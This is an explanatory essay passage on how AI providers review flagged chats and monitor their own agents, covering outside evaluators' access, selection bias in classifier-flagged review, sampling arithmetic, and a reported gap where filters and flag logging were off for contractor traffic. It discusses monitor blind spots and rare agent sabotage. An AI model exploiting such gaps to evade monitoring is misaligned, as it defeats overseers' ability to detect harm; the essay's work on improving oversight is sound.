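Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparable statement about what it learns from reviewing flagged Claude chats. Its earlier privacy policy allowed it to train its safety team's models on those chats, but that isn't evidence that it did so or that the models improved.

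Outsiders can check some changes by comparing old and new versions of a policy, or by sending a chatbot the same invented conversations before and after an update. But they can't see classifier labels or thresholds, and an improvement in the chatbot's answers wouldn't show whether a reviewer's finding caused it. OpenAI's promised safety report could supply some of the missing information by including a few dated examples that trace a reviewer's finding to a change and its measured effect.

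Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but companies may limit what they see or publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for the evaluation organisation METR. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

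METR had much more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That assessment didn't cover flagged chats, but a provider would have even more reason to keep its flagging thresholds secret.

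Anthropic now plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could confirm that a review finding had changed a threshold without publishing the threshold. Anthropic's announcement focuses on how it develops and oversees AI, so it is unclear whether the evaluators will also examine the review of customers' chats.

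### Learning only from flagged conversations

Reviewers mostly see conversations that the software has already flagged, so a provider that acts on every finding can still get a distorted picture. This is a form of selection bias, in which the cases available for study differ systematically from the rest.

Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 real threats, of which users state 600 openly and only hint at the other 400. A classifier flags 90% of the open threats and 5% of the hints, along with 9,440 harmless conversations. Even reviewers who make no mistakes will find only 560 real threats among the 10,000 flagged conversations, and 20 of those will be hints. Hints make up 40% of all the threats but less than 4% of the threats that reviewers see.

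If engineers retrain the classifier on the reviewers' decisions, it will probably get better at telling open threats from crime fiction, but it will learn very little about hinted threats. It could get worse at detecting those if the engineers treat every unflagged conversation as harmless, because the 440 missed threats would then be labelled safe. The provider would see precision rise and might conclude that the system was improving, while the classifier still missed at least 44% of real threats.

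Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, as Grow Therapy's clinicians do, can reveal the problem. This works well for fairly common faults. If 2% of unflagged conversations are poor, a random sample of 500 will include about ten. Threats are much rarer. In the example, only one unflagged conversation in 2,250 contains a threat, so a reviewer would expect to find about two in 5,000.

A provider can make this more efficient by reading a larger share of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. It then has to correct for having read some groups more heavily than others:

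estimated missed threats = sum over all groups of (threats found ÷ share of the group read)

Suppose 20,000 conversations just below the threshold contain 240 of the missed threats, and the other 970,000 unflagged conversations contain 200. Reviewers read 10% of the first group and find 24 threats. They read 1% of the second group and find two. The estimated total is 24 ÷ 0.10 plus 2 ÷ 0.01, or 440, which is correct. If they happened to find four threats in the second group instead of two, the estimate would be 640.

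Engineers could also use the 26 threats themselves to identify wording that the classifier misses, then search for similar conversations instead of waiting for more threats to appear in a random sample.

Reading unflagged conversations intrudes considerably on users' privacy. The reviewers in this example would read 11,700 of them, more than the 10,000 that the software flagged, and nearly all would come from people who had threatened nobody. A provider could have a stronger model read the sample first and show people only the conversations it marks as suspicious. That would protect most users' privacy, but the stronger model might miss the same hints as the classifier, so people would still have to read a small sample to check it.

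Random reading is easier to justify for a lab's own agents, because the transcripts mostly record the lab's own work. If Anthropic's staff read 50 random unflagged transcripts a week, they would have a 93% chance of seeing a problem that affected one transcript in 1,000 within a year, but only about a 0.3% chance for a problem that affected one in a million. Random reading can therefore reveal a common problem that the monitors miss, but a lab worried about rare sabotage also needs to run tests with planted flaws.

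Sampling fails if the pool leaves out part of the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap. About 50,000 people had access to Claude models through platforms that collect human feedback. From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging of flags on these platforms. None of the roughly 133 million exchanges could reach reviewers through a flag, so reviewers had no findings that could prompt a correction. Anthropic could have noticed the mistake sooner by regularly comparing the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers checked.
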